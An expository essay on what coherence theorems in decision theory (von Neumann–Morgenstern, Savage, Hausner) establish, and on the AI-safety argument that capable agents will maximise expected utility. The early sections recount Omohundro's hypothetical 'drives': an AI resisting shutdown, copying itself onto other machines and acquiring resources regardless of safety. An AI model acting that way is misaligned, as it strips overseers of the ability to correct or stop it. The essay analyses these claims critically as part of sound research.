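# What coherence theorems establish about rational agents

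## The argument from coherence and the terms it uses

Coherence theorems are results in decision theory, the study of how agents choose between options, that link consistent preferences to the maximisation of expected utility. An agent can be anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a program. Most of the theorems date from the middle of the twentieth century and come from economics and statistics. Since 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used them to argue that capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, even if nobody designed them to. They reason that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, which means roughly that it will give up things it wants and get nothing in return, and that capable AI systems will not do this.

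The argument is still in use. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, Levine (2026) gives the coherence theorems as one reason to expect agents to maximise expected utility.

### The terms

The argument starts from a preference relation, which is the agent's comparison of options. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but does not weakly prefer Y to X, as when someone would rather have tea than coffee. It is indifferent if it weakly prefers each option to the other, as a shopper is between two identical cartons of milk.

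In everyday talk, people often confuse indifference with a preferential gap, in which an agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Someone with offers from a nursing course and an orchestra may have such a gap. A small bonus shows the difference. If one of the milk cartons has a pound coin taped to it, the shopper takes that carton, but adding a pound to the nurse's starting salary leaves the choice between offers as hard as before. An agent with no preferential gaps has complete preferences.

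A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A bus that arrives on time nine days in ten and twenty minutes late on the tenth is a lottery in this sense, and so, trivially, is a sure thing. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes in a way that reproduces the agent's preferences. The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

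EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a commuter's utilities are 10 for arriving on time, 2 for arriving twenty minutes late, and 8 for taking a train that always gets in five minutes late. The bus is on time with probability 0.9 and twenty minutes late otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and a commuter who maximises expected utility takes it. Taking the train does not by itself break any rule, because the commuter may have different utilities. If being twenty minutes late is worth −20 to her, the bus's expected utility is only 7, which is less than the train's 8. The theorist infers the numbers from the choices. Calling an agent "representable as an expected-utility maximiser" means that some set of numbers fits all of its preferences at once, not that the agent calculates anything.

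A dominated strategy is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Paying for a parking space next to an equally convenient free one is an example. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Writers on AI who describe an agent as being exploited or shooting itself in the foot usually mean much the same thing.

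### Three steps, and one more

With these terms in place, the argument is short:

1. There are theorems to the effect that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is representable as an expected-utility maximiser.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

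Step 1 is a mathematical claim, and it is disputed whether any theorem establishes quite that. Step 2 is a forecast about machines that mostly do not exist yet. "Liable to" means only that there is some possible run of choices in which the agent would lose out, even if it never meets a trickster.

Most people who make the argument go beyond step 3 and say that an expected-utility maximiser will pursue goals in a recognisable sense, and that for almost any goal it will have reason to gather resources, keep itself running and resist changes to its goals. This last step takes the argument from consistency to danger, and it depends on what the utility function is about.

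### Where the argument came from

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, ran a company that was trying to build software that could understand and rewrite itself. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro 2007), a San Francisco talk that summarised a longer paper, he tried to describe what any such system would be like, whatever its original design. The classical theorists had begun with axioms, a list of things a rational agent has to accept. Omohundro thought this a poor starting point for machines, since it is hard to argue that an AI that developed in some complicated way must obey a particular list. He thought it a much stronger argument to show that an agent that breaks the axioms ends up worse off as a result.

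Omohundro replaced axioms with what he called vulnerabilities. Anything an agent might want to do takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and a vulnerability is whatever uses these up with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His example is someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who will therefore drive in circles. He added vulnerabilities in bets with known odds, like roulette, and in bets where people can only estimate the odds, like a horse race. In the second kind, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the agent accepts and loses on however things turn out. His theorem is that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities "must behave as a rational economic agent", by which he meant one that has a utility function and a set of probabilities and picks the action with the highest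 expected utility.

The proof is in an appendix to the paper, and Smith (2008) summarised it in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*. In the part on cycles, an adversary charges the agent a little for each move around the loop and repeats. The other part deals with lotteries. Suppose an agent values A at £10, B at nothing, and a fifty-fifty chance of A or B at £6. A bookmaker sells it the lottery for £6, tosses the coin, and buys back A for £10 or B for nothing. He pays out £5 on average, so he makes an average of £1 a round. The agent may come out ahead in any one round, and its loss becomes close to certain only over many repetitions. Smith admired the derivation because it "hardly depends on any axioms at all", but noted that it needs a background model in which something like money exists and agents will pay it to reach states they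 prefer.

Omohundro argued that a self-improving system will look ahead to situations it has never met, and that it has an incentive to repair any weakness it finds there. Evolution, by contrast, corrects only the mistakes that actually come up. He gave the example of a bird that took its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Evolution would have corrected this behavior if shiny bumpers had been common in the species' past.

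Omohundro then moved from the theorem to behaviour, naming four "drives": towards efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources, and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) is mainly about these drives, and describes them as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. It opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and go after resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the 2007 talk, however, Omohundro allowed that an agent need not follow a drive that conflicts with its top-level goals, though it will be at some disadvantage if it doesn't. He urged designers to choose the utility function with care while they still could.

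The best-known later statement of the argument is *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the risks of AI since the early 2000s. He begins by asking why an AI would care that expected utility is popular with academics, and he answers with examples. In one, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than if she had done nothing. She gave four apples for each orange but received only two or three when she traded oranges back, so no single exchange rate between the fruits can explain her trades. Yudkowsky claims that whenever an observer cannot see an agent's choices as fitting some consistent set of values and probabilities, the agent must be losing something it wants,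 and that a large family of theorems supports this in many different ways.

Yudkowsky qualified this argument in several ways. In another of his examples, a hospital administrator named Robert spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as possible. Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. His spending is consistent with a price of $510,000 per life, but also with $590,000, and he may never have let himself think of a price at all. Yudkowsky also granted that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replied that a powerful AI will still look coherent to people if its remaining lapses are too subtle for them to spot. He said in a footnote that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one should exist. For an actual theorem, he pointed to the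 statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he said he did not know how to reduce to a simple demonstration. He offered expected utility only as the obvious interim guess for how a sufficiently advanced machine would look from outside, by default and at least approximately.

### Theorems and arguments

The phrase "coherence theorem" covers quite different kinds of result. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page from the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, defines them as theorems showing that an agent suffers some penalty unless it can be viewed as consistent in some way. It also includes theorems that involve no penalty and show that beliefs or decisions with certain properties map onto a certain mathematical structure.

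Results of this mapping kind include representation theorems, which prove that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximising some quantity. In the most famous, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised the expectation of a utility function. Levine calls this the classical coherence theorem. It involves no trades, bookmaker or losses, but it is easy to confuse with a result about exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast, describes it as a proof that any decision process which does not fit expected utility is open to exploitation. Omohundro's own reworking was meant to add that conclusion.

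Theorems about sure loss do include a penalty. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if a coin lands heads, and 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it lands tails. If they buy both, they spend £1.30 and receive exactly £1. Dutch book theorems show more generally that betting prices which break the rules of probability expose the bettor to a guaranteed loss. These theorems are about how strongly an agent believes things, not what it wants. Wald's theorem is also about avoiding dominated strategies, but Arbital's version assumes a utility function for the agent, so it cannot be the reason to think the agent has one.

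Money-pump arguments are meant to supply that reason. Each describes an agent that violates an axiom about preferences and constructs a series of offers that leaves the agent worse off. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory in this way. Even a simple pump needs assumptions beyond the preferences themselves. In Yudkowsky's version, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to change to pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and end with the slice they started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky adds in footnotes that the preference is strong enough to be worth a penny and that the person would rather have the penny than not. A further assumption is that they take each offer as it comes and do not refuse the first because they can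 see where the series leads. Once such a rule for choosing is fixed, the loss follows by arithmetic. But the claim that a sensible agent would follow the rule is a premise about rational choice, which someone can deny without making a mathematical mistake, so money pumps count as arguments and not as theorems.

### What the argument is supposed to show

Philosophers who use money pumps generally want to conclude that rationality requires a given axiom. A proof that the axioms lead to expected utility does not establish this by itself. *Risk*, a chapter of course notes in decision theory, points out that after the theorem, one still has to explain why its axioms should be requirements of rationality. The philosophers' claim is about how an agent ought to choose, so the fact that many people choose otherwise is not evidence against it. Omohundro thought the economists' rational agent was a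 poor model of human beings and expected it to fit machines much better.

That expectation belongs to a separate claim, the prediction that advanced AI will satisfy the axiom, and the prediction needs some process that would make it come true. Omohundro proposes that an AI would deliberately repair itself. Arbital is less specific and supposes that whatever made the AI so capable also removed the self-defeating behaviour that people could notice. Levine appeals to competition, in which agents that trade themselves into poverty are displaced by agents that do not. He adds that reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, scores actions with a numerical reward and so builds in an objective from the start. If Omohundro was right about the bird, competition removes only the inconsistencies that something in the environment punishes, while a system that inspects itself might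 remove more. *AI prediction case study 5* treats the claim that an AI will seek to re-express its goals as a utility function as a key assumption of Omohundro's, not as a consequence of the theorem.

The remaining claim is that the agent will behave in a goal-directed way, meaning that it will steer the world towards certain outcomes, and protect itself and gather resources to do so. Omohundro's chess program, for example, might have a utility function equal to the total number of games it wins. It wins no games while switched off, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. It may win more often with more hardware, so it also has a reason to acquire hardware. Both reasons depend on the utility function being about games won in the future. Omohundro stated this condition when he introduced the drives, which he said apply to an agent "if its goals are improved by having more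 resources".

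## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

According to the argument from coherence, advanced agents will be representable as expected-utility maximisers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 theorem gives the exact conditions under which an agent can be represented this way. It extends a simpler theorem about choices without risk.

### Ranking without risk

A utility function u represents an agent's preferences over a finite set of options that involve no risk if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when the agent weakly prefers X to Y. Such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive.

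One direction of the theorem follows from the properties of real numbers. Suppose u exists. For any X and Y, either u(X) ≥ u(Y) or u(Y) ≥ u(X), so the preferences are complete. If u(X) ≥ u(Y) and u(Y) ≥ u(Z), then u(X) ≥ u(Z), so the preferences are transitive.

For the other direction, we can build u by counting. Let u(X) be the number of options Z in the set such that the agent weakly prefers X to Z, including X itself. Suppose the agent weakly prefers X to Y. If it also weakly prefers Y to some option Z, then by transitivity it weakly prefers X to Z. So every option counted in u(Y) is also counted in u(X), and u(X) ≥ u(Y).

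Now suppose the agent does not weakly prefer X to Y. By completeness, it weakly prefers Y to X, so by the same reasoning everything in X's count is in Y's count. Y's count also includes Y itself, by completeness applied to Y and Y, but X's count does not. So u(Y) is greater than u(X). The two cases together show that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when the agent weakly prefers X to Y.

Counting doesn't work if either axiom fails. Omohundro's driver, whose preferences between San Francisco, Palo Alto and Berkeley run in a circle, prefers each city to one other. Each city therefore gets a count of 2, which makes them tie even though she has a strict preference between every pair. Someone with a preferential gap between a nursing job and an orchestra gives each a count of 1, while the nursing job with an extra pound of salary gets 2. The improved nursing job then ranks above the orchestra, although she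 doesn't prefer it. No other assignment of numbers would work, because any preferences that a utility function represents are complete and transitive.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove the same result by giving the worst options the number 1, removing them, giving the worst of the remaining options 2, and so on. Their example is a customer choosing among 2,000 cinema seats who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible, near the exit. The rightmost seat in the front row gets 1 and the leftmost seat in the back row gets 2,000.

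These numbers represent only the order of the options. If an agent ranks a first, b and c level, and d last, counting gives 4, 3, 3 and 1, while peeling gives 3, 2, 2 and 1. Osborne and Rubinstein's example uses 5, −1, −1 and −17. All three lists are correct, so the size of the gap between c and d has no meaning. Averaging such numbers is also pointless, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. Suppose two options have utilities 2 and 4, and two others have 0 and 5. A coin toss between the first two averages 3, and one between the others averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, above the first.

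### Why infinite sets need more

When there are infinitely many options, sometimes no utility function can represent complete and transitive preferences. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options by one feature and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. The cinema customer has preferences of this kind, but a utility function could represent them because there were finitely many seats.

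Suppose instead that someone is choosing between red and blue ribbons, whose length can be any positive real number. She prefers a longer ribbon whatever its colour, and between ribbons of the same length she prefers red. Her preferences are complete and transitive. If a utility function represented them, then at each length it would give the red ribbon a higher number than the blue one, and there would be a fraction between the two numbers. Since she prefers any longer ribbon to any shorter one, the gaps for different lengths would not overlap, so each length would have a different fraction. That is impossible, because all the fractions can be put in a single endless list, and no such list can hold all the positive real numbers. So no utility function represents her preferences. *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides, has an example with the same structure.

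Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found a mistake in a finance textbook by Fama and Miller, who claimed that completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function over bundles of goods in any real-numbered quantities. The mistake matters for choices under risk because the set of lotteries is infinite even when the set of outcomes is finite. With two outcomes there is one lottery for every probability from 0 to 1, which Osborne and Rubinstein draw as the points of a line segment, and with three outcomes the lotteries fill a triangle.

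### The axioms

Lotteries also let us measure how far apart two options are. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which traces the idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926, gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We adjust the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and a trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If it happens at a tiny chance, Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam.

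This reasoning assumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from conditions on her preferences. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. X and Z can themselves be lotteries, and the theorem treats a lottery whose prizes are lotteries as identical to the single lottery with the same overall chances. The axioms are these:

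- **Completeness:** for all lotteries X and Y, the agent weakly prefers X to Y or weakly prefers Y to X.
- **Transitivity:** for all lotteries X, Y and Z, if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it weakly prefers X to Z.
- **Independence:** for all lotteries X, Y and Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the agent weakly prefers X to Y if and only if it weakly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z.
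- **Continuity:** for all lotteries X, Y and Z, if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that it strictly prefers pX + (1−p)Z to Y, and strictly prefers Y to qX + (1−q)Z.

Suppose someone prefers an opera ticket to a football ticket. If a coin lands heads, she gets one of the two tickets, and if it lands tails, she gets a book token. Independence requires her to prefer the opera ticket as the prize for heads, since the prize for tails is the same whichever ticket that is.

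Continuity means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Many people feel that they would rather get nothing than accept any risk of death for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

The "if and only if" in independence is needed. An agent could strictly prefer a certain prize to any uncertain chance of it, but be indifferent between all the uncertain chances, including no chance at all. No utility function fits this agent, because a 0.5 chance of the prize would need an expected utility halfway between those of winning and losing. Mixing two lotteries with a third can turn the agent's strict preference into indifference, but never reverses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's wording of independence runs only from the original lotteries to the mixtures. The agent satisfies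 that wording and the other axioms on the encyclopedia's list, but is excluded by the two-way version.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that, for all lotteries L and M, the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Any other function that does this has the form au + b, where a is positive.

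Deriving the axioms from the utility function is easier than the reverse. Expected utilities are numbers, so completeness and transitivity follow as they did without risk. Independence holds because the expected utility of pX + (1−p)Z is p·EU(X) + (1−p)·EU(Z), and the second term is the same when Y replaces X, so it cancels from the comparison. Continuity holds because expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain, and so changes smoothly as they change.

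The harder direction starts from the axioms and constructs u.

1. **Fix the ends of the scale.** Since there are finitely many outcomes, and preferences between them are complete and transitive, there is a best outcome A and a worst outcome C. (If the agent is indifferent between A and C, it is indifferent between everything, and any constant u will do.) Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

2. **Show that a bigger chance of A is better.** Compare a 0.5 chance of A with a 0.4 chance, with C otherwise in both cases. The two lotteries agree on nine tenths of the probability. On the remaining tenth, the first gives A and the second gives C. By independence the shared nine tenths make no difference, so the agent strictly prefers the first. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.

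3. **Find a matching mixture for each outcome.** Take an outcome B that falls strictly between A and C. A low enough chance of A is worse than B and a high enough chance is better, so somewhere there is a cut-off between the two. If the mixture at the cut-off were strictly better than B, continuity would allow a slightly smaller chance of A that was still better than B, and the cut-off would have to be lower. If it were strictly worse, a slightly larger chance would still be worse, and the cut-off would have to be higher. So the agent is indifferent between B and the mixture at the cut-off. Let u(B) be the probability of A in that mixture.

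4. **Substitute.** Take any lottery L, and replace each outcome in it with its matching mixture of A and C. By independence the agent is indifferent to each replacement, and by transitivity it is indifferent between L and the end result. The only outcomes left are A and C. If L gave outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the overall chance of A is now p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the expected utility of L.

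So the agent is indifferent between any lottery and a chance of A equal to that lottery's expected utility. By step 2, the agent prefers whichever lottery corresponds to the bigger chance. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, also builds the utility function from a best and a worst prize.

A player in a raffle prefers a piano (A) to a violin (B), and a violin to nothing (C). She is indifferent between a violin for certain and a 0.6 chance of the piano, so u(B) = 0.6. She can choose a ticket with a 0.7 chance of the violin or one with a 0.45 chance of the piano, with nothing otherwise in either case. Since she values the violin as much as a 0.6 chance of the piano, the first ticket is as good as a 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 chance of the piano. That is worse than a 0.45 chance, so she must choose the second ticket, even though it makes her less likely to win a prize.

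Her answer to the one question about the violin and the 0.6 chance therefore determines all her other choices between lotteries over these three prizes. If she takes the first ticket, she has violated one of the axioms. In a case like this, with three outcomes and known chances, the theorem leads to predictions that can turn out false.

Computers have checked the theorem's proof. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formalises the theorem for one proof-checking program. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises it for another, Lean 4, and covers both the existence and uniqueness of the utility function. Disputes about what the theorem implies for AI concern whether agents satisfy the axioms and, if they do, what it means for them to have a utility function.

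### What the numbers mean

The proof set the ends of the scale at 1 and 0, but any two numbers would have worked, provided the best outcome got the larger. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but the greater of two rises in temperature is the same on both. For the traveller, the Stanford Encyclopedia gives Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff the utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, and then 1, 4 and 5, which come from multiplying the first set by four and adding one. On both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. On the second scale Bangkok also has four times the utility of Amsterdam, but that ratio is meaningless because it depends on where the scale starts.

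The numbers also can't be compared between people. The theorem gives two travellers the same utility function if they have identical preferences over every lottery between these cities, even if the cities range from terrible to wonderful for one traveller and from bad to quite bad for the other.

Uniqueness also depends on averaging. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper, argues that other functions can generate the same preferences if we combine their values by a different rule. In the raffle, for example, we could give the piano 10, the violin about 3.98 and nothing 1. To score a ticket, we raise each prize's number to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The violin ticket scores about 2.63 and the piano ticket about 2.82, so the piano ticket still ranks higher. This rule always gives the same ranking as expected utility, because each new number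 is 10 raised to the power of the old one. We therefore can't tell from the player's choices whether she is averaging the old numbers or multiplying powers of the new ones.

### Without continuity

Continuity is the axiom people most often treat as a technicality. Gustafsson set out to defend all four axioms with money pumps, but for continuity he found only what he called "almost a money-pump argument". An agent that violates continuity might choose whichever lottery gives it the higher chance of survival, and compare expected amounts of money only when those chances are exactly equal. It would refuse to take even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death for ten pounds.

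This agent's preferences are complete and transitive. They also satisfy independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks every difference between them by the same factor and reverses none. But no single utility function represents them. The agent prefers getting ten pounds to getting nothing, and getting nothing to dying, but it never prefers a lottery between ten pounds and death to getting nothing, however small the chance of death.

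In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, can be represented by a list of utility functions in order of priority. The agent compares two lotteries by the first function that gives them different expected utilities, and prefers the one with the higher value. The expected-utility theorem is the special case in which the list has only one function. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation of Hausner's result, and Blume and colleagues, in *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, describe the list as a hierarchy.

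For the argument about AI, losing continuity makes little difference. A lexicographic agent still maximises the expected value of the function at the top of its list, and uses the others only to break exact ties. If survival is at the top and most actions affect its chance of survival at least slightly, money will rarely affect its choices. *VNM expected utility theory*, an online forum post, suggests reading indifference in the original theorem in roughly this way, as not caring enough about a difference to give up any chance of something important. Losing completeness or independence is more serious. An agent with a preferential gap cannot have a utility function of either kind, and an agent that violates independence may not be maximising the expected value of anything.

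### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms, but it gives no reason to think that any actual agent's preferences do. People often violate them. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers 36 questions comparing nine holiday packages in pairs. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had answered, and only 15% of them gave fully transitive answers. A quarter of all respondents contradicted themselves over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same weekend with its features listed in a different order.

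The proof also gives no reason why an agent's preferences ought to be complete. It assumes completeness, so it cannot settle whether rationality requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that many philosophers think rationality does not require people to be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The proof also cannot show that an agent would be worse off for breaking an axiom, since it involves no trades or losses.

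Even if an agent satisfies all four axioms, the theorem shows only that it acts as if it had a utility function. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, writes of an individual who "possesses (or acts as if possessing)" one. The raffle player might multiply 0.7 by 0.6, follow a rule her mother taught her, or consult a long table that happens to list the right answer for every pair of tickets. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare this with a cash machine, which we can represent as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

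Meacham and Weisberg also give an example in which the representation is wrong about what an agent wants. Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences between courses of action unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do so, but he still chooses the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences have not changed, the theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, which no longer describe what he desires. Meacham and Weisberg accept that someone could argue that desires and preferences are too closely connected for anyone to be in this state, but they point out that this would be a further claim about psychology and not part of the theorem. They conclude that such theorems cannot by themselves justify the rule that agents should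 maximise expected utility, since Holmes's preferences satisfy every axiom while he acts against his own desires.

Levine warns that the reward used to train an AI system is likewise often not the utility function that the system maximises afterwards, especially when the system is used in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Even if the system's preferences satisfied all four axioms, the utility function would have to be worked out from those preferences, and it might be quite different from the reward.

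The theorem derives utility from preferences, so utility cannot also explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways of understanding expected utility. In one, utilities and probabilities determine what an agent should prefer. In the other, to which the theorem belongs, the theorist derives utilities from the agent's preferences. Saying that the raffle player wants the piano ticket "because it has the higher expected utility" then means only that this choice fits with her others. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, notes that economists use expected utility theory to explain choices as well as to predict them. Consistent preferences are enough for prediction, but utility can explain a choice only if it measures something else about the agent, such as how strongly she desires each prize. The theorem does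 not establish that it does.

Finally, the theorem takes the probabilities as given. The raffle player can read hers off the ticket, but few decisions are like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit when the outcome depends on the weather. She may have good statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how reliable they are and whether they apply that day. Her probabilities therefore depend on her beliefs, and the theorem provides no way to infer beliefs from choices.

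## Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem

The mountaineer's choice depends on how likely she thinks a storm is, how much she wants to reach the summit, and how much she fears bad weather. An observer who sees her stay in camp can't tell whether she expects a storm or thinks one unlikely but dreads it.

Bets can help to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose an agent can choose to receive a bar of chocolate either if there is a storm tomorrow or if there isn't. If she strictly prefers the first option, she presumably thinks a storm is more likely than not. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that preferences could reveal both an agent's probabilities and utilities, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he did not give a full proof. The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar result from different axioms in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. In the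 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved another for a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

### Savage's postulates

In Savage's framework, a state is a way the world might be that the agent can't control, and an event is a set of states. An outcome is something that matters to the agent, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, walking without an umbrella leads to a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. Taking an umbrella leads to a comfortable stroll in both states.

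If f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s, the expected utility of f is:

U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)u(f(sₙ))

This is the same kind of average as before, but the probabilities now have to come from the agent's preferences between acts. Savage placed these conditions on the preferences:

- **P1:** The agent's preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
- **P2:** If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are.
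- **P3:** The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs, leaving aside events it treats as impossible.
- **P4:** If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it would do the same with any other prize.
- **P5:** The agent is not indifferent between all acts.
- **P6:** If the agent strictly prefers one act to another, there is a way to divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing either act's outcome in any one of them, however drastically, would not affect the preference.

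Savage added a seventh postulate for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

### The sure-thing principle

P2 resembles independence, with events in place of known chances. Most decision theorists call it the sure-thing principle. Suppose a cyclist is comparing plans for Saturday:

| Plan | If it is dry | If it rains |
|---|---|---|
| f | coast | cinema |
| g | hills | cinema |
| f′ | coast | stay at home |
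| g′ | hills | stay at home |

If she weakly prefers f to g, P2 requires her to weakly prefer f′ to g′. The plans in each pair differ only if it is dry, and both pairs then offer the same choice between the coast and the hills. The principle applies in the same way to any event and any outcomes. Many people violate both P2 and independence in a set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

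Savage himself used the name "sure-thing principle" for a looser idea. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote his example of a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win.

Savage used this idea to motivate both P2 and P3, and Baccelli and Hartmann prove that each is equivalent to a rule for reasoning case by case. For P3, the rule is that the agent weakly prefers one act to another if the first act's outcome is at least as good in every event, and strictly prefers it if the outcome is also strictly better in some event the agent thinks possible. The rule for P2 is similar, but the agent compares the acts on one event at a time, with their outcomes everywhere else made equal.

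Reasoning case by case can go wrong when an act affects which state comes about. Suppose a smoker will either live to old age or die young. She enjoys smoking, so she would rather smoke in either case. But she may have good reason to quit, because smoking makes an early death more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Savage would need to describe the states differently, perhaps by how prone her body is to harm from tobacco, which her choice does not affect. But to find such states, the theorist must know something about her beliefs before using her preferences to work them out.

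### From preferences to probabilities

If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u, such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when the expected utility of f, calculated from P and u, is at least that of g. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, u is unique except for its scale and zero point.

Savage derived the probabilities before the utilities. He defined an agent as thinking A at least as likely as B if it weakly prefers staking a prize on A to staking the same prize on B. The first five postulates make this a consistent ranking of events, and P6 makes it possible to turn the ranking into numbers. Suppose an agent thinks all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally likely. It would rather stake a prize on rain than on 307 of these sequences, but would rather stake it on 308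 of them than on rain. Its probability for rain must then be between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.3. More tosses would give a more exact figure. Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery, so Savage could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to find the utilities.

This method requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which is fairly easy to accept because we can always imagine tossing the coin again. It also requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which is harder to accept. These assignments include constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, such as one that gives a miserable wet stroll even when it doesn't rain.

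More detailed descriptions of the outcomes make this problem worse. Someone who likes lemonade better in hot weather will violate P3 if the outcome is described only as "I drink lemonade". The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore recommends outcomes like "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's set of acts then includes an act that produces this outcome in cold weather. Nobody could perform such an act, and it is unclear what it would mean to prefer it to something else.

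### When value depends on the state

A farmer's choices between bets fit probabilities of 0.5 for a dry summer and 0.5 for a wet one, with each sum of money having the same utility in both. Now change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, multiply all the utilities for a dry summer by 0.625, and multiply all those for a wet summer by 2.5. A bet that had a utility of 10 in a dry summer and 4 in a wet one now has utilities of 6.25 and 10:

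0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 7

Every other bet also keeps its expected utility, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. So the farmer would make the same choices between bets whether she thinks a wet summer is as likely as a dry one, or thinks it much less likely but expects money to matter four times as much to her if her crops fail.

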